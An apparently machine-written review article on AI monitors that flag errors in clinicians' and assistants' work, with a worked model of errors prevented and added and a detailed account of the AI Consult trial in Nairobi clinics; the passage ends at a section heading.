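# Monitoring models that watch people working with AI assistants: effects on user behaviour and on the errors caught

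## What a supervisory monitor does and how its effect is measured

A supervisory monitor is an AI model that reviews work while a person or another AI system is doing it and can respond to what it finds. The work might be a doctor's treatment plan, a command that a coding program is about to run, or a chatbot's draft reply to a distressed user. The idea is older than language models. Industrial plants have alarms, and radiologists have worked for some twenty years with software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Those systems compare a measurement with a limit or look for one kind of pattern. A language model can read free text, so it can also check clinical notes, program code and whole conversations.

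Monitors can review a person's work, the work of an assistant (the AI system that does the task or advises on it), or the conversation between the two. AI Consult, a tool in Kenyan primary care clinics, reviews a person's work by commenting on the notes a clinician writes. It is the only AI system involved, so a study of it measures the combined effect of monitoring and AI help. Automatic reviewers in coding tools review an assistant's work by passing or blocking an agent's commands, and the person may hardly notice them. Monitors that review conversations look for problems that wouldn't show in either side's words alone, such as a chatbot that keeps agreeing with someone in crisis.

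The difference matters for measurement because it determines who has to act on an alert, such as a clinician who must change a plan or a coding agent that must choose another command. The same formula covers both cases, but one number in it depends on human attention and the other on model behaviour.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where an AI system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, where someone monitors the work and steps in when needed. In the paper, the overseers are people supported by software. A supervisory monitor takes over part of the overseer's job, often with a human still overseeing it.

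### Encouraging, warning, intervening

A monitor can respond at three strengths: encouraging, warning and intervening. An *encouraging* monitor reassures or nudges the user, as when a writing tool reports that an email draft reads as friendly and clear. A *warning* monitor flags a problem and leaves the choice to the user, as when a mail program detects the word "attached" but no attachment and asks whether to send anyway. An *intervening* monitor blocks an action, replaces it or forces a review, as when a company mail server holds a message full of card numbers until a colleague approves it. Industry has used intervention for a long time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, put the simple hardware interlock at one end of the range of machine defences against human error.

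Encouragement can do harm by reassuring someone whose work contains a mistake. A warning, by contrast, prevents nothing until someone acts on it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide the supervision of AI into control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, and oversight, which detects and remedies failures or works through policy. They class an anomaly detector that alerts a human as oversight, and add that preventive oversight ultimately needs control.

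### From an alert to a prevented error

A monitor intercepts an error when three things happen in order: it detects the error, the person or assistant acts on the alert, and the action corrects the error before harm follows. Written as a product:

errors prevented = cases × error rate × detection rate × heeding rate × rate of correct repair

The detection rate is the share of real errors that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't. The heeding rate is the share of alerts that the person or assistant acts on. Because the terms are multiplied together, a low value for any one of them keeps the product low. A monitor that flags every error but has a heeding rate of 10% stops at most a tenth of the errors.

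Breast screening shows why a monitor's ability to detect errors should be measured separately from how people respond to its flags. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the second of two readers missed the cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 32 of those, the first reader had missed it too. In the other 13, AI had flagged the cancer and the second reader dismissed the flag. A better detector might have helped with the 32, but it would not have helped with the 13, because the AI had already detected those cancers.

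Monitors also cause errors. A monitor-induced error is one that would not have happened without the monitor, and the plainest kind comes from following a wrong alert:

errors added = cases × (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate × rate at which wrong alerts are followed × rate at which following them does harm

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions that the monitor flags. When the monitor blocks actions instead of warning about them, this share is called the false-block rate.

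Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 cases, 5% of which contain an error. If it detects 90% of errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound cases, it would flag 45 of the 50 errors and 95 of the 950 sound cases, so only 32% of its 140 alerts would be correct. If people heed 60% of the true alerts and repair 80% of the errors they act on, they would fix 21.6 errors. If they also follow 20% of the false alerts, and half of those do harm, they would add 9.5 errors. The net effect would be 12.1 fewer errors.

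Now hold every rate fixed and make errors rarer or more common:

| Error rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Errors fixed | Errors added | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 43.2 | 9.0 | +34.2 |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 21.6 | 9.5 | +12.1 |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 8.6 | 9.8 | −1.2 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 4.3 | 9.9 | −5.6 |

As the error rate falls, the monitor fixes proportionally fewer errors but adds almost as many as before, because nearly all cases are sound to begin with. With these numbers, it fixes as many errors as it adds when the error rate is about 2.3%. Below that rate it does more harm than good if all errors count equally, but errors are seldom equally serious. If each error fixed were a dangerous prescription and each error added were an unnecessary blood test, the monitor could be worth using even at an error rate of 1%. Gaube and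 colleagues therefore judge oversight by the severity of harms as well as their likelihood.

The example optimistically assumes that people can tell true alerts from false ones fairly well, since they act on 60% of the true alerts and only 20% of the false ones. If they could not tell them apart and acted on 60% of all alerts, they would still fix 21.6 errors but would add 28.5. Most of the benefit in the original example therefore comes from people's ability to judge alerts, which the monitor's accuracy figures do not include.

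A hard block removes that discrimination because every alert, true or false, stops something. With the other rates unchanged, blocking fixes 36 errors and adds 47.5. The choice between warning and blocking therefore depends largely on how much harm false blocks do. If only one in ten does harm, the added errors drop back to 9.5 and the net gain rises to 26.5, so blocking makes sense.

### Why most alerts can be wrong when the detector is good

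Signal detection theory, which describes how detectors pick signals out of noise, provides two terms for describing a monitor. Its *sensitivity*, written d′, is how well it separates errors from sound cases, and its *criterion* is how much evidence it requires before raising an alert. Lowering the criterion catches more errors but also produces more false alarms, so improving both at once requires higher sensitivity.

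A person who sees an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right, which neither property measures. This probability is the *positive predictive value*, calculated as true alerts divided by all alerts. The *negative predictive value* is the probability that nothing is wrong when the monitor gives no alert. Both depend on how common errors are. As errors get rarer, the positive predictive value falls and the negative predictive value rises. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that warnings of dangerous conditions are often mostly false, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict, because the danger is so rare. They also noted that operators often respond slowly or not at all.

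The error rate depends partly on the person being monitored. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* (Meyer and Bitan, 2002) shows that a warning system therefore generally loses diagnostic value as its operator improves. A careful clinician makes fewer errors, so a larger share of the alerts that clinician receives is false. The people with the best grounds for ignoring a monitor may be the ones who need it least. But if a monitor teaches its users to make fewer mistakes, its alerts will also become less reliable.

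### How people respond to alerts

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) measured how people's behaviour changes with the share of alarms that are correct. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They used mental arithmetic to order supplies while a red or green light indicated the quality of each container. When the light was red, they could send the container for rework or let it pass. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two. The detector controlling the light had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% for everyone. The groups differed only in how often containers were faulty, which varied the share of correct alarms from 10% to 90%.

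By the second block of trials, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while students whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Psychologists call ignoring alarms that are often wrong the *cry-wolf effect*.

That was rational, because ignoring an alarm that is usually wrong earns the most points when the stakes are equal either way and there is no means of checking. It also freed the students to do more arithmetic. Many people less rationally answered a share of the alarms roughly equal to, or somewhat above, the share that were right, though they had no way of knowing which ones deserved an answer.

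A related problem is *alert fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to alerts or approval requests as they accumulate. Low-value alerts speed up the decline, but volume alone can also cause it. In the worked example, the heeding rate would start at 60% and fall over the weeks, so a short trial could miss the effect.

The opposite failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, instead of checking for oneself. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when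 the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones. The AI was fake and the experimenters chose its error rate, so the study measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real tool would mislead them.

Automation bias makes people heed both true and false alerts more often, and alert fatigue makes them heed both less often. A designer wants people to heed true alerts more often than false ones. Manzey and colleagues found that it helps to let people check the alarms. When students in their second experiment could check an alarm against the raw data, which took some time, the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. Making the check more laborious did not undo this improvement, but adding another task did affect it. This fits the finding in *Complacency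 and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, that people grow complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention, as happens to busy clinicians and programmers.

### What silence does

A monitor is silent most of the time, and its silence also affects what users do. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting when an alert comes, from *reliance*, which is refraining from action or precaution as long as none does. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance, but some experiments that Manzey and colleagues review found that false alarms reduce both. The students in their own experiment relied heavily on the green light. In the three groups where it was most trustworthy, every student left at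 least nine in ten green-lit containers alone.

Relying on a monitor's all-clear is sensible when it is nearly always right, but it becomes a problem when it replaces checking the person used to do. Bainbridge anticipated this problem in 1983. She wrote that people cannot keep effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. That leaves the question of who notices when the alarm fails, because operators stop checking a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

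In the worked example, a monitor with the same accuracy can reduce or increase the number of errors that get through, depending on whether clinicians keep rereading their notes. Suppose that, without the monitor, they reread their notes and catch 20 of the 50 errors, so 30 get through. If they keep rereading after the monitor is added and catch the same share of the errors it leaves unfixed, about 26.5 get through, including the 9.5 it causes. If they stop rereading because the monitor is there, 37.9 get through, which is more than with no monitor.

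Real people presumably fall somewhere in between. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested one part of this with 152 volunteers, none of them radiologists, who searched mammograms for cancers that were present in 10% of the images. A simulated aid gave its verdict in words beside the image. It flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 clear images. Overall, volunteers missed more cancers when the aid had failed to flag them. The gap was wider when the aid put a message on every image, labelling unflagged ones "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely", than when it left unflagged images blank. Volunteers missed the fewest cancers overall with the version that displayed "Cancer Present" on suspect images and left the rest blank.

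One of the four experiments had the opposite result, with more misses on flagged cancers than on unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain it. They also had no condition without an aid, so the difference in misses combines the benefit of a correct flag with the harm of a wrong all-clear. Even so, the experiments suggest that any monitor that shows a green tick when it finds nothing may lead people to check less themselves.

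Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision software, propose the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence of safety. They distinguish it from automation bias, which they limit to advice the system actually gives, because the usual remedy for automation bias is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the system's suggestion, and that is hard to apply when no suggestion appears. They also argue that the harm goes unrecorded, since an incident report will show that a doctor missed something but will contain no AI output. This second claim seems too strong for monitors that check every case, because those can log a "nothing found" verdict as easily as an alert. However, the log would not show whether the doctor looked less carefully afterwards. Karraz and Shahin present the idea as a proposition to test, and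 nobody has yet validated a measure of it.

### Ways of measuring the effect

No single kind of study measures every term in the formula. In a *simulation*, researchers run the monitor on invented or replayed cases, sometimes with another model playing the person. They know where the errors are because they put them there, so they can measure detection and false alarms cheaply and precisely. They also choose how common errors are, which readers easily forget. If half the cases in the test set contain errors, 90% of the alerts from the monitor in the worked example will be right, compared with 32% in the clinic, where the error rate was 5%.

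*Red-teaming* means trying to get bad actions past the monitor. It measures the miss rate under attack, which may be far higher than the miss rate on honest mistakes, and it reveals kinds of failure that nobody had thought to simulate. It does not show how often such attempts occur in ordinary use.

Measuring whether a monitor's messages are heeded requires real people, or a real assistant when the assistant must respond. A *controlled experiment* varies one feature of the monitor, such as the wording of a message, and records what people do. Asking people whether they trust the monitor is a poor substitute. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour, accepting a wrong output or delegating what one should not, and they note that trust and reliance do not rise and fall together in any simple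 way. Experiments can also count misses, which is hard to do in hospitals because, as Patterson and Kunar remark, a radiologist learns of a missed cancer only if the woman develops symptoms before her next screening. However, experiments are less realistic, since volunteers who review 300 mammograms for course credit are not responsible for patients.

In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign people, sites or cases by chance to work with or without the monitor and compare the outcomes. This is the only design on the list that directly measures the net effect, including errors the monitor causes and checks people stop doing because of it. It needs many cases when serious harm is rare. If the trial detects no effect, researchers can tell which step failed only if they also recorded the alerts and what people did about them.

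*Production logs*, the records of a monitor in daily use, let researchers track how often alerts fire, how often people override them, and whether people heed them less over months, all at a scale no experiment can match. They are weak on misses because an undetected error leaves no alert to count, so somebody has to review a sample of unflagged cases independently to find them. Researchers also cannot tell from logs alone what people would have done without the monitor. *Shadow mode* partly fills that gap. The monitor runs on live work and records its alerts but shows them to no one, so researchers can see what it would have flagged while people work as usual. They can then compare these cases with cases where the alerts were visible, ideally assigned at random, to measure how much difference people's responses to the alerts made.

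## Traffic-light alerts in Kenyan clinics: how clinicians responded

Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has used shadow mode to study a monitor called AI Consult with real patients. In early 2025, half of its clinicians could see the tool's warnings and half could not. Those who saw the warnings ended up making fewer errors, but in the first month they left almost as many serious alerts unresolved as those who could not see them.

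Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised intern year. Clinical officers treat every age group and nearly every kind of complaint. Penda's first attempt at software support was a set of reminders built on decision trees (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Within a year of launch, adherence to clinical guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, though other quality work was going on too. The reminders covered only some common conditions, whereas a language model can comment on any note.

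### What appears on the screen

A check starts when the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields of the electronic record and moves on. The fields are for the chief complaint, clinical notes, tests ordered, diagnosis and medications. The software sends everything written so far, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It also sends a prompt that describes Penda's clinics, summarises the relevant guidelines and gives sample answers for each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. The clinician can keep working while the check runs.

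A green alert shows a tick on the screen. A yellow alert, for moderate concerns, shows a ringing bell that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert, for safety-critical problems, opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician can then change the plan, which triggers a fresh check, or leave it as it is. Red alerts are therefore warnings that stop just short of intervention, since they require clinicians to look at a problem but not to act on it.

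In one case from the study, a clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis in a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea and prescribed rehydration salts and metronidazole, an antimicrobial. The stool test had found no parasites. AI Consult gave a red alert, on the grounds that metronidazole should not be used to treat uncomplicated gastroenteritis without a protozoal infection, and the clinician removed it from the prescription.

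The model's only input is what the clinician has typed, so it can't catch a mistake that depends on a symptom nobody wrote down. It can also miss details in the notes. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything.

### What testing changed

Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. When checks ran too early, the model commented on unfinished notes. Running the check when the clinician left a field turned out to be about the right time. At first, though, closing a red pop-up also triggered a check, so a clinician in the middle of a sentence could dismiss one alert and immediately get another about the unfinished section. Engineers found this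 loop in testing and removed it.

Penda also had to adjust the alert thresholds. In early tests, the model often gave red alerts for missing details in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the details were missing, but acting on every alert would have changed note-taking at Penda more than they thought realistic. Penda therefore made the prompt more lenient about histories, accepting more misses in exchange for alerts that clinicians would still read. It kept the prompt strict about vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, by adding examples in which missing vital signs triggered a red alert. Feedback from clinicians later led Penda to drop alerts about tests its clinics didn't offer and, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

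The first design had only the red pop-up. Penda added the yellow bell because many useful comments were too minor to justify an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians could not tell whether the model had found nothing or was still working, so they waited in case an alert was coming.

That is a good reason for a tick, but it may also lead people to check less themselves, a risk suggested by Patterson and Kunar's mammogram experiments. At Penda, physicians who later reviewed the notes still found a clinically meaningful treatment error in 34% of visits where the last check on the treatment plan had come back green. For diagnosis, the figure was 21%. Korom and colleagues do not report whether the tick made clinicians reread their notes less.

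Replies slowed only after launch, when many clinicians were working at once, and advice arrived too late to use. Penda's staff discovered this by sitting in on visits, and engineers then cut the average reply time to under three seconds. Penda also chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, judging that the loss from clinicians ignoring a slower reasoning model's advice would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

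### The version that waited for a click

Much of this design was a response to the first AI Consult, which Penda launched in February 2024. To use that version, clinicians had to press a button and choose what kind of feedback to get. Korom and colleagues put its use at about 60% of visits. But *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians used it in only 21.7% of the 258,106 visits logged from February to the start of October 2024. The share rose from 4% to 47% over those eight months, so the two accounts are compatible if use kept growing until Penda replaced the tool in January 2025.

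In interviews, clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that they tended to skip the button when a case looked familiar. Some pressed it only for complex or ambiguous cases. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it means the monitor doesn't check the visits in which a clinician is confident and wrong. When a monitor runs only on request, the formula for errors prevented must also include the share of errors that occur in visits where someone requests a check.

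User ratings didn't reveal this problem. Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up, but the same clinicians didn't use the tool in most visits. When they did ask it for advice, Penda's reviewers saw many cases in which clinicians didn't follow correct, usable advice. With the second version, clinicians no longer had to ask, but they still had to act on what it found.

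### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Some clinicians left before the start, leaving 57 with visible alerts and 49 with the tool in shadow mode. Because both groups worked in the same clinics, differences between neighbourhoods should largely cancel out. The published total is 39,849 visits, but the tabulated figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. The larger number probably comes from transposed digits, since OpenAI's summary gives the alert group 20,859 visits where the paper has 20,589.

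A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then reviewed the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They knew the visits came from Kenyan primary care, but they had not heard of AI Consult and did not know which group a visit belonged to. They scored the history, the investigations (the tests ordered), the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results start from 1 March, after a month of induction. The last two columns below show approximate error rates, calculated from the published reductions and numbers needed to treat.

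| | Relative reduction in errors (95% interval) | Number needed to treat | Error rate without alerts | Error rate with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% (22–41%) | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Investigations | 10% (1–19%) | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | 13.9 | 57% | 50% |

The *number needed to treat*, a term from drug trials, is here the number of visits in which a clinician must have AI Consult for one fewer visit to contain an error. Treatment errors fell by about 7.2 percentage points, so the number needed to treat is 100/7.2, or about 14. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, AI Consult would prevent treatment errors in nearly 29,000. After Korom and colleagues adjusted for patients' characteristics and for the fact that each clinician saw hundreds of patients, the reductions in history, diagnosis and treatment errors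 remained statistically significant, but the reduction in investigation errors did not.

More than half of the visits without alerts in the table contained a treatment error. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a comment from a diagnostic-safety programme in San Francisco, warns that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic error may have inflated the reductions. The high baseline mainly affects the absolute reductions. If the same 13% relative reduction held in a clinic where only 5% of treatment plans contained an error, the number needed to treat would be about 157. High error rates also make the alerts look more accurate, because a red alert shown at random on treatment plans at Penda would have been right more than half the time.

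The scale for investigations counted missing tests as errors, but a clinician who ordered needless tests scored a 3 or a 4, which did not count as an error. A monitor that prompted everyone to order more tests could therefore improve this score but never worsen it. The physicians separately listed the faults they saw, and they marked unjustified tests in 15.8% of visits with alerts and 13.9% of visits without. That difference could easily be chance, but needless testing is a harm one would expect from a cautious monitor, and the main measure could not detect it.

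The median visit was also longer for clinicians with alerts, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without. With one treatment error avoided per 13.9 visits, that is roughly 48 extra minutes of a clinician's time for each error avoided, although the same time also yielded better histories and diagnoses. In a clinic where patients are waiting, the extra time could be the tool's main drawback.

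### Ignored alerts, then coaching

To see whether clinicians acted on alerts, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the next check should be yellow or green. A visit left in red means the clinician did not see the alert, did not read it, or read it and disagreed.

The rate would be hard to interpret on its own, because some red alerts clear unseen when a clinician fills in a missing detail later in the visit. It could be compared with the rate in shadow mode, where clinicians did not see the alerts. At the start of the study the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda reviewed a number of red alerts, found them mostly sound, and decided that it had to work on clinicians' behaviour as well as the software.

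From March, respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly coaching. Training sessions covered real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Penda asked clinicians who wrote up their notes after the visit to write them during it, so that the advice would come before the patient left with the medicine. Each clinician with alerts also received their own left-in-red rate and their decile rank among colleagues, and many were surprised at how they compared. The rate in the alert group then fell to 20%, while in the shadow group it stayed at about 40%.

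The differences in treatment and diagnostic errors also grew after the induction month. Clinicians with alerts made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without them during induction, a difference compatible with no effect, and 12.7% fewer in the main period. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16.0%, while the reduction in investigation errors shrank slightly.

Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that coaching was essential. It probably helped, but other things changed between February and March. The tool had become faster and its prompts better, red alerts had not always appeared in the early weeks, and clinicians had had a month of practice. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap. Coaching wasn't randomly assigned, so the study can't show how often Penda's clinicians would have heeded alerts from a working tool without it.

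The same problem affects the headline result. Clinicians in the alert group got alerts, coaching and peer rankings, and those in the shadow group got none of these, so the 13% reflects the combined effect of all three. Some evidence points to the alerts themselves. In visits that set off at least one red alert in the relevant category, diagnostic errors were 31.5% lower in the alert group and treatment errors 18% lower. These reductions are larger than in visits overall, whereas general encouragement to be careful would have helped in all visits. The comparison isn't clean, because clinicians with alerts were by then setting off fewer of them, and the visits that still set off red alerts may have been different from those in the shadow group.

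Another weakness of the left-in-red rate as a target is that it counts every unheeded alert as a failure, even when the alert was wrong. The reviewing physicians found no meaningful treatment error in 32% of visits left in red for treatment, and no meaningful diagnostic error in 54% of those left in red for diagnosis. Some of that is noise, since two physicians reading the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error. But a ranking based on this rate rewards clinicians equally for obeying mistaken and correct alerts. By the end of the study, the clinicians at the tenth percentile had cut their rate from 20% to zero, so they hardly ever ended a visit in disagreement with the model. Whether that is good depends on how many of their last few red alerts were warranted. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they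 had disengaged.

### Learning, or writing for the monitor

Clinicians who received alerts also began to trigger fewer of them. The share of their visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while the shadow group's share stayed at 45–50%. A first check in a category runs before the clinician has received any advice on it, so Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes.

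This accounts for a good part of the improvement. By the end, about 35% of visits in the alert group started red and 20% stayed red. In the shadow group, 45–50% started red and 40% stayed red. So perhaps half of the gap in visits left in red was already there before clinicians saw an alert in that visit. This calculation is rough because a visit can start without a red alert and get one later.

It is less certain what clinicians were learning. The model reads their notes, so the easiest way to avoid an alert is to write fuller ones. Notes in the alert group were longer from the start, at about 500 characters compared with 400 in the group without alerts, and grew to 600 once coaching began. The largest drop in errors was in history-taking, which reviewers could judge only by what the clinician had written down. Among specific faults, one of the biggest changes was in missing notes on the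 physical examination, which reviewers marked in 45% of visits without alerts and 34% of visits with them. That drop could mean that clinicians examined more patients or only that they recorded more of their examinations.

Improvements to the consultation and to the paperwork are sometimes hard to separate. In one published example, a yellow alert contained a question about how often a ten-month-old was passing loose stools, and the final note gave an interval of four to six hours. The clinician presumably asked the mother, in which case the alert improved both.

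Drug choices are better evidence of real learning, because a child who doesn't get an unnecessary antibiotic is better off however the note is worded. Reviewers marked inappropriate medication in 59% of visits without alerts and 52% with them. First checks on treatment alone were also red less often in the alert group, by 10–15 percentage points. Clinicians might have learned which phrases justify a prescription, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

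Korom and colleagues also had two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, score the same kind of notes using the physicians' instructions. GPT-4.1 found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors and o3 found 19.1%, compared with the physicians' 12.7%. For history, both models put the reduction at about 46%. The models' results are open to suspicion because clinicians who had spent weeks meeting one OpenAI model's standards may have picked up a style that other OpenAI models also rate highly. Korom and colleagues raise *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The physicians' estimate is safer because they had no such connection to the tool.

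A direct test would be to switch off the alerts for trained clinicians and see whether the share of their first checks rated red stays at 35%. The improvement should last for a while if they had learned medicine, but they would have little reason to keep it up if they had only been writing to avoid alerts. Obong'o and colleagues note that there is little research on what happens to care when such a tool is taken away.

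### Safety reports and two deaths

Staff at Penda can file a report whenever a patient is harmed or nearly harmed. They filed twelve during the study, seven about patients in the alert group and five about patients in the shadow group. For each report, Penda's clinical team checked whether AI Consult had contributed to the harm or could have prevented it.

Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the shadow group and so could not see the several red alerts AI Consult logged, which recommended a closer look at the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician was in the alert group. Several red alerts recommended oxygen and another assessment of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the case came early in the induction month, when red alerts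 did not reliably appear and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them. Penda judged both deaths potentially preventable if the clinicians had been able to see the advice and had followed it.

In both cases the model had detected the problem, so a better model would not have helped either patient, but a working pop-up might have.

Four other reports, two from each group, also concerned alerts that were hidden or that clinicians missed or disregarded, including one about an unsafe prescription for a newborn. In three reports from the alert group, the tool failed to offer a safer alternative after one clinician misdiagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, another prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and a third overlooked a positive test for a stomach infection. In the remaining three, the clinician had never entered the necessary information or the patient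 had left early.

Penda had twelve reports from about 40,000 visits and found none in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. This is weak reassurance, because people report only harm that they notice and think worth reporting, and they would rarely report a needless test or a slightly worse drug. A later audit and a randomised trial at Penda looked for harm more directly.

### Who paid, and what the reviewers could see

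OpenAI makes the model used in AI Consult. It also funded the study, recruited the physician reviewers, and took part in the analysis and writing. Most of the other authors work for Penda, which built the tool. Random allocation and blinded reviewers limit how much these interests could have biased the main result. The researchers published their analysis code but withheld the data to protect patient privacy, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis.

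Blinding was also incomplete. Reviewers did not know which group a visit came from, but notes from the alert group were longer and followed the tool's criteria for a good note. Physicians may well give the same care a better score when the note is fuller. Agreement between reviewers was only fair by the usual standard, with kappa values between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide real differences between groups, but a shared preference for thorough notes would make care in the alert group look better even if it was the same.

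Patient outcomes gave little evidence of whether the alerts helped. When Penda's staff phoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the alert group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the shadow group. The difference was not statistically significant, and staff got answers for fewer than four in ten visits. Most people who go to a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so researchers would need far more patients to detect an effect.

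Whether patients later sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Of those who had received inappropriate medication, 7.9% did so, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues think some patients want a prescription and go elsewhere if they don't get one. A monitor that reduces needless antibiotic prescriptions could therefore lower satisfaction while improving care.

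The study probably understates the benefit of the alerts. Clinicians from both groups shared clinics, so the shadow group may have picked up good habits from the alert group. One clinician said that better notes had had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without alerts.

### An emergency department where use fell

Emergency department doctors at Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, used a comparable tool less over time. The tool, Shaked, runs on several language models. The hospital's *Artificial Intelligence as a Decision Making Tool in Emergency Department*, which seems to be the registration of the same study, describes a system that reads structured data from the patient's record and recommends diagnoses and treatments. This system is closer to an assistant than a monitor because it proposes a plan instead of checking the doctor's.

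*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), an early-stage evaluation of Shaked in live use, reported that the tool fitted safely into the department's work but that adoption declined steadily over the four-week pilot. In *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, a physician's commentary on what appears to be the same trial, Yesil (2026) argues that the tool was accurate but doctors stopped clicking on it because they were tired. Tiredness can explain a decline within a shift, but a decline from week to week needs another cause, such as fading novelty or a growing sense that the answers weren't useful enough to keep clicking.

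Clinicians also had to click to use the first version of AI Consult, and its use rose more than tenfold in eight months, so the need to click can't be the whole explanation. Penda had trained its clinicians repeatedly, appointed enthusiasts at the clinics, and added a short version of the advice when people complained about its length. Its clinicians also see walk-in patients at a steadier pace than is possible in an emergency department.

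If Shaked had run automatically, its recorded use would have stayed at 100%, but doctors who had lost interest could still have dismissed its output. The hospital would have needed something like the left-in-red rate to notice. Penda's study can't rule out a similar decline later. Its main period lasted seven weeks, with coaching throughout, so it did not test whether clinicians would keep heeding alerts after the coaching stopped.

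Rambam had been using Shaked for six months by July 2026, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). Its developers say it has cut the time it takes to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. Shahaf (2026), in *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans make more mistakes"), reports a warning from one of them, Shahar Shelly, that doctors could gradually lose the ability to think without help. Korom and colleagues believe they saw the opposite in Nairobi. They and Shelly could both be right, because the tools come in at different points. A clinician at Penda writes a diagnosis and a plan before AI Consult comments on them, and so gets practice in every visit, whereas Shaked offers its own suggestions. Shelly proposes building the system so that it leaves one step of each decision for the doctor to complete.

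## The same clinics: harmful advice, ignored alerts and patient outcomes

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) audited Penda's records by having physicians read AI Consult's advice and check what clinicians did with it. The physicians found harmful advice in about one visit in thirteen. Much of the same team then ran a randomised trial that followed patients for two weeks. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes, but the trial found no clear effect on their patients' recovery.

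### What the audit counted

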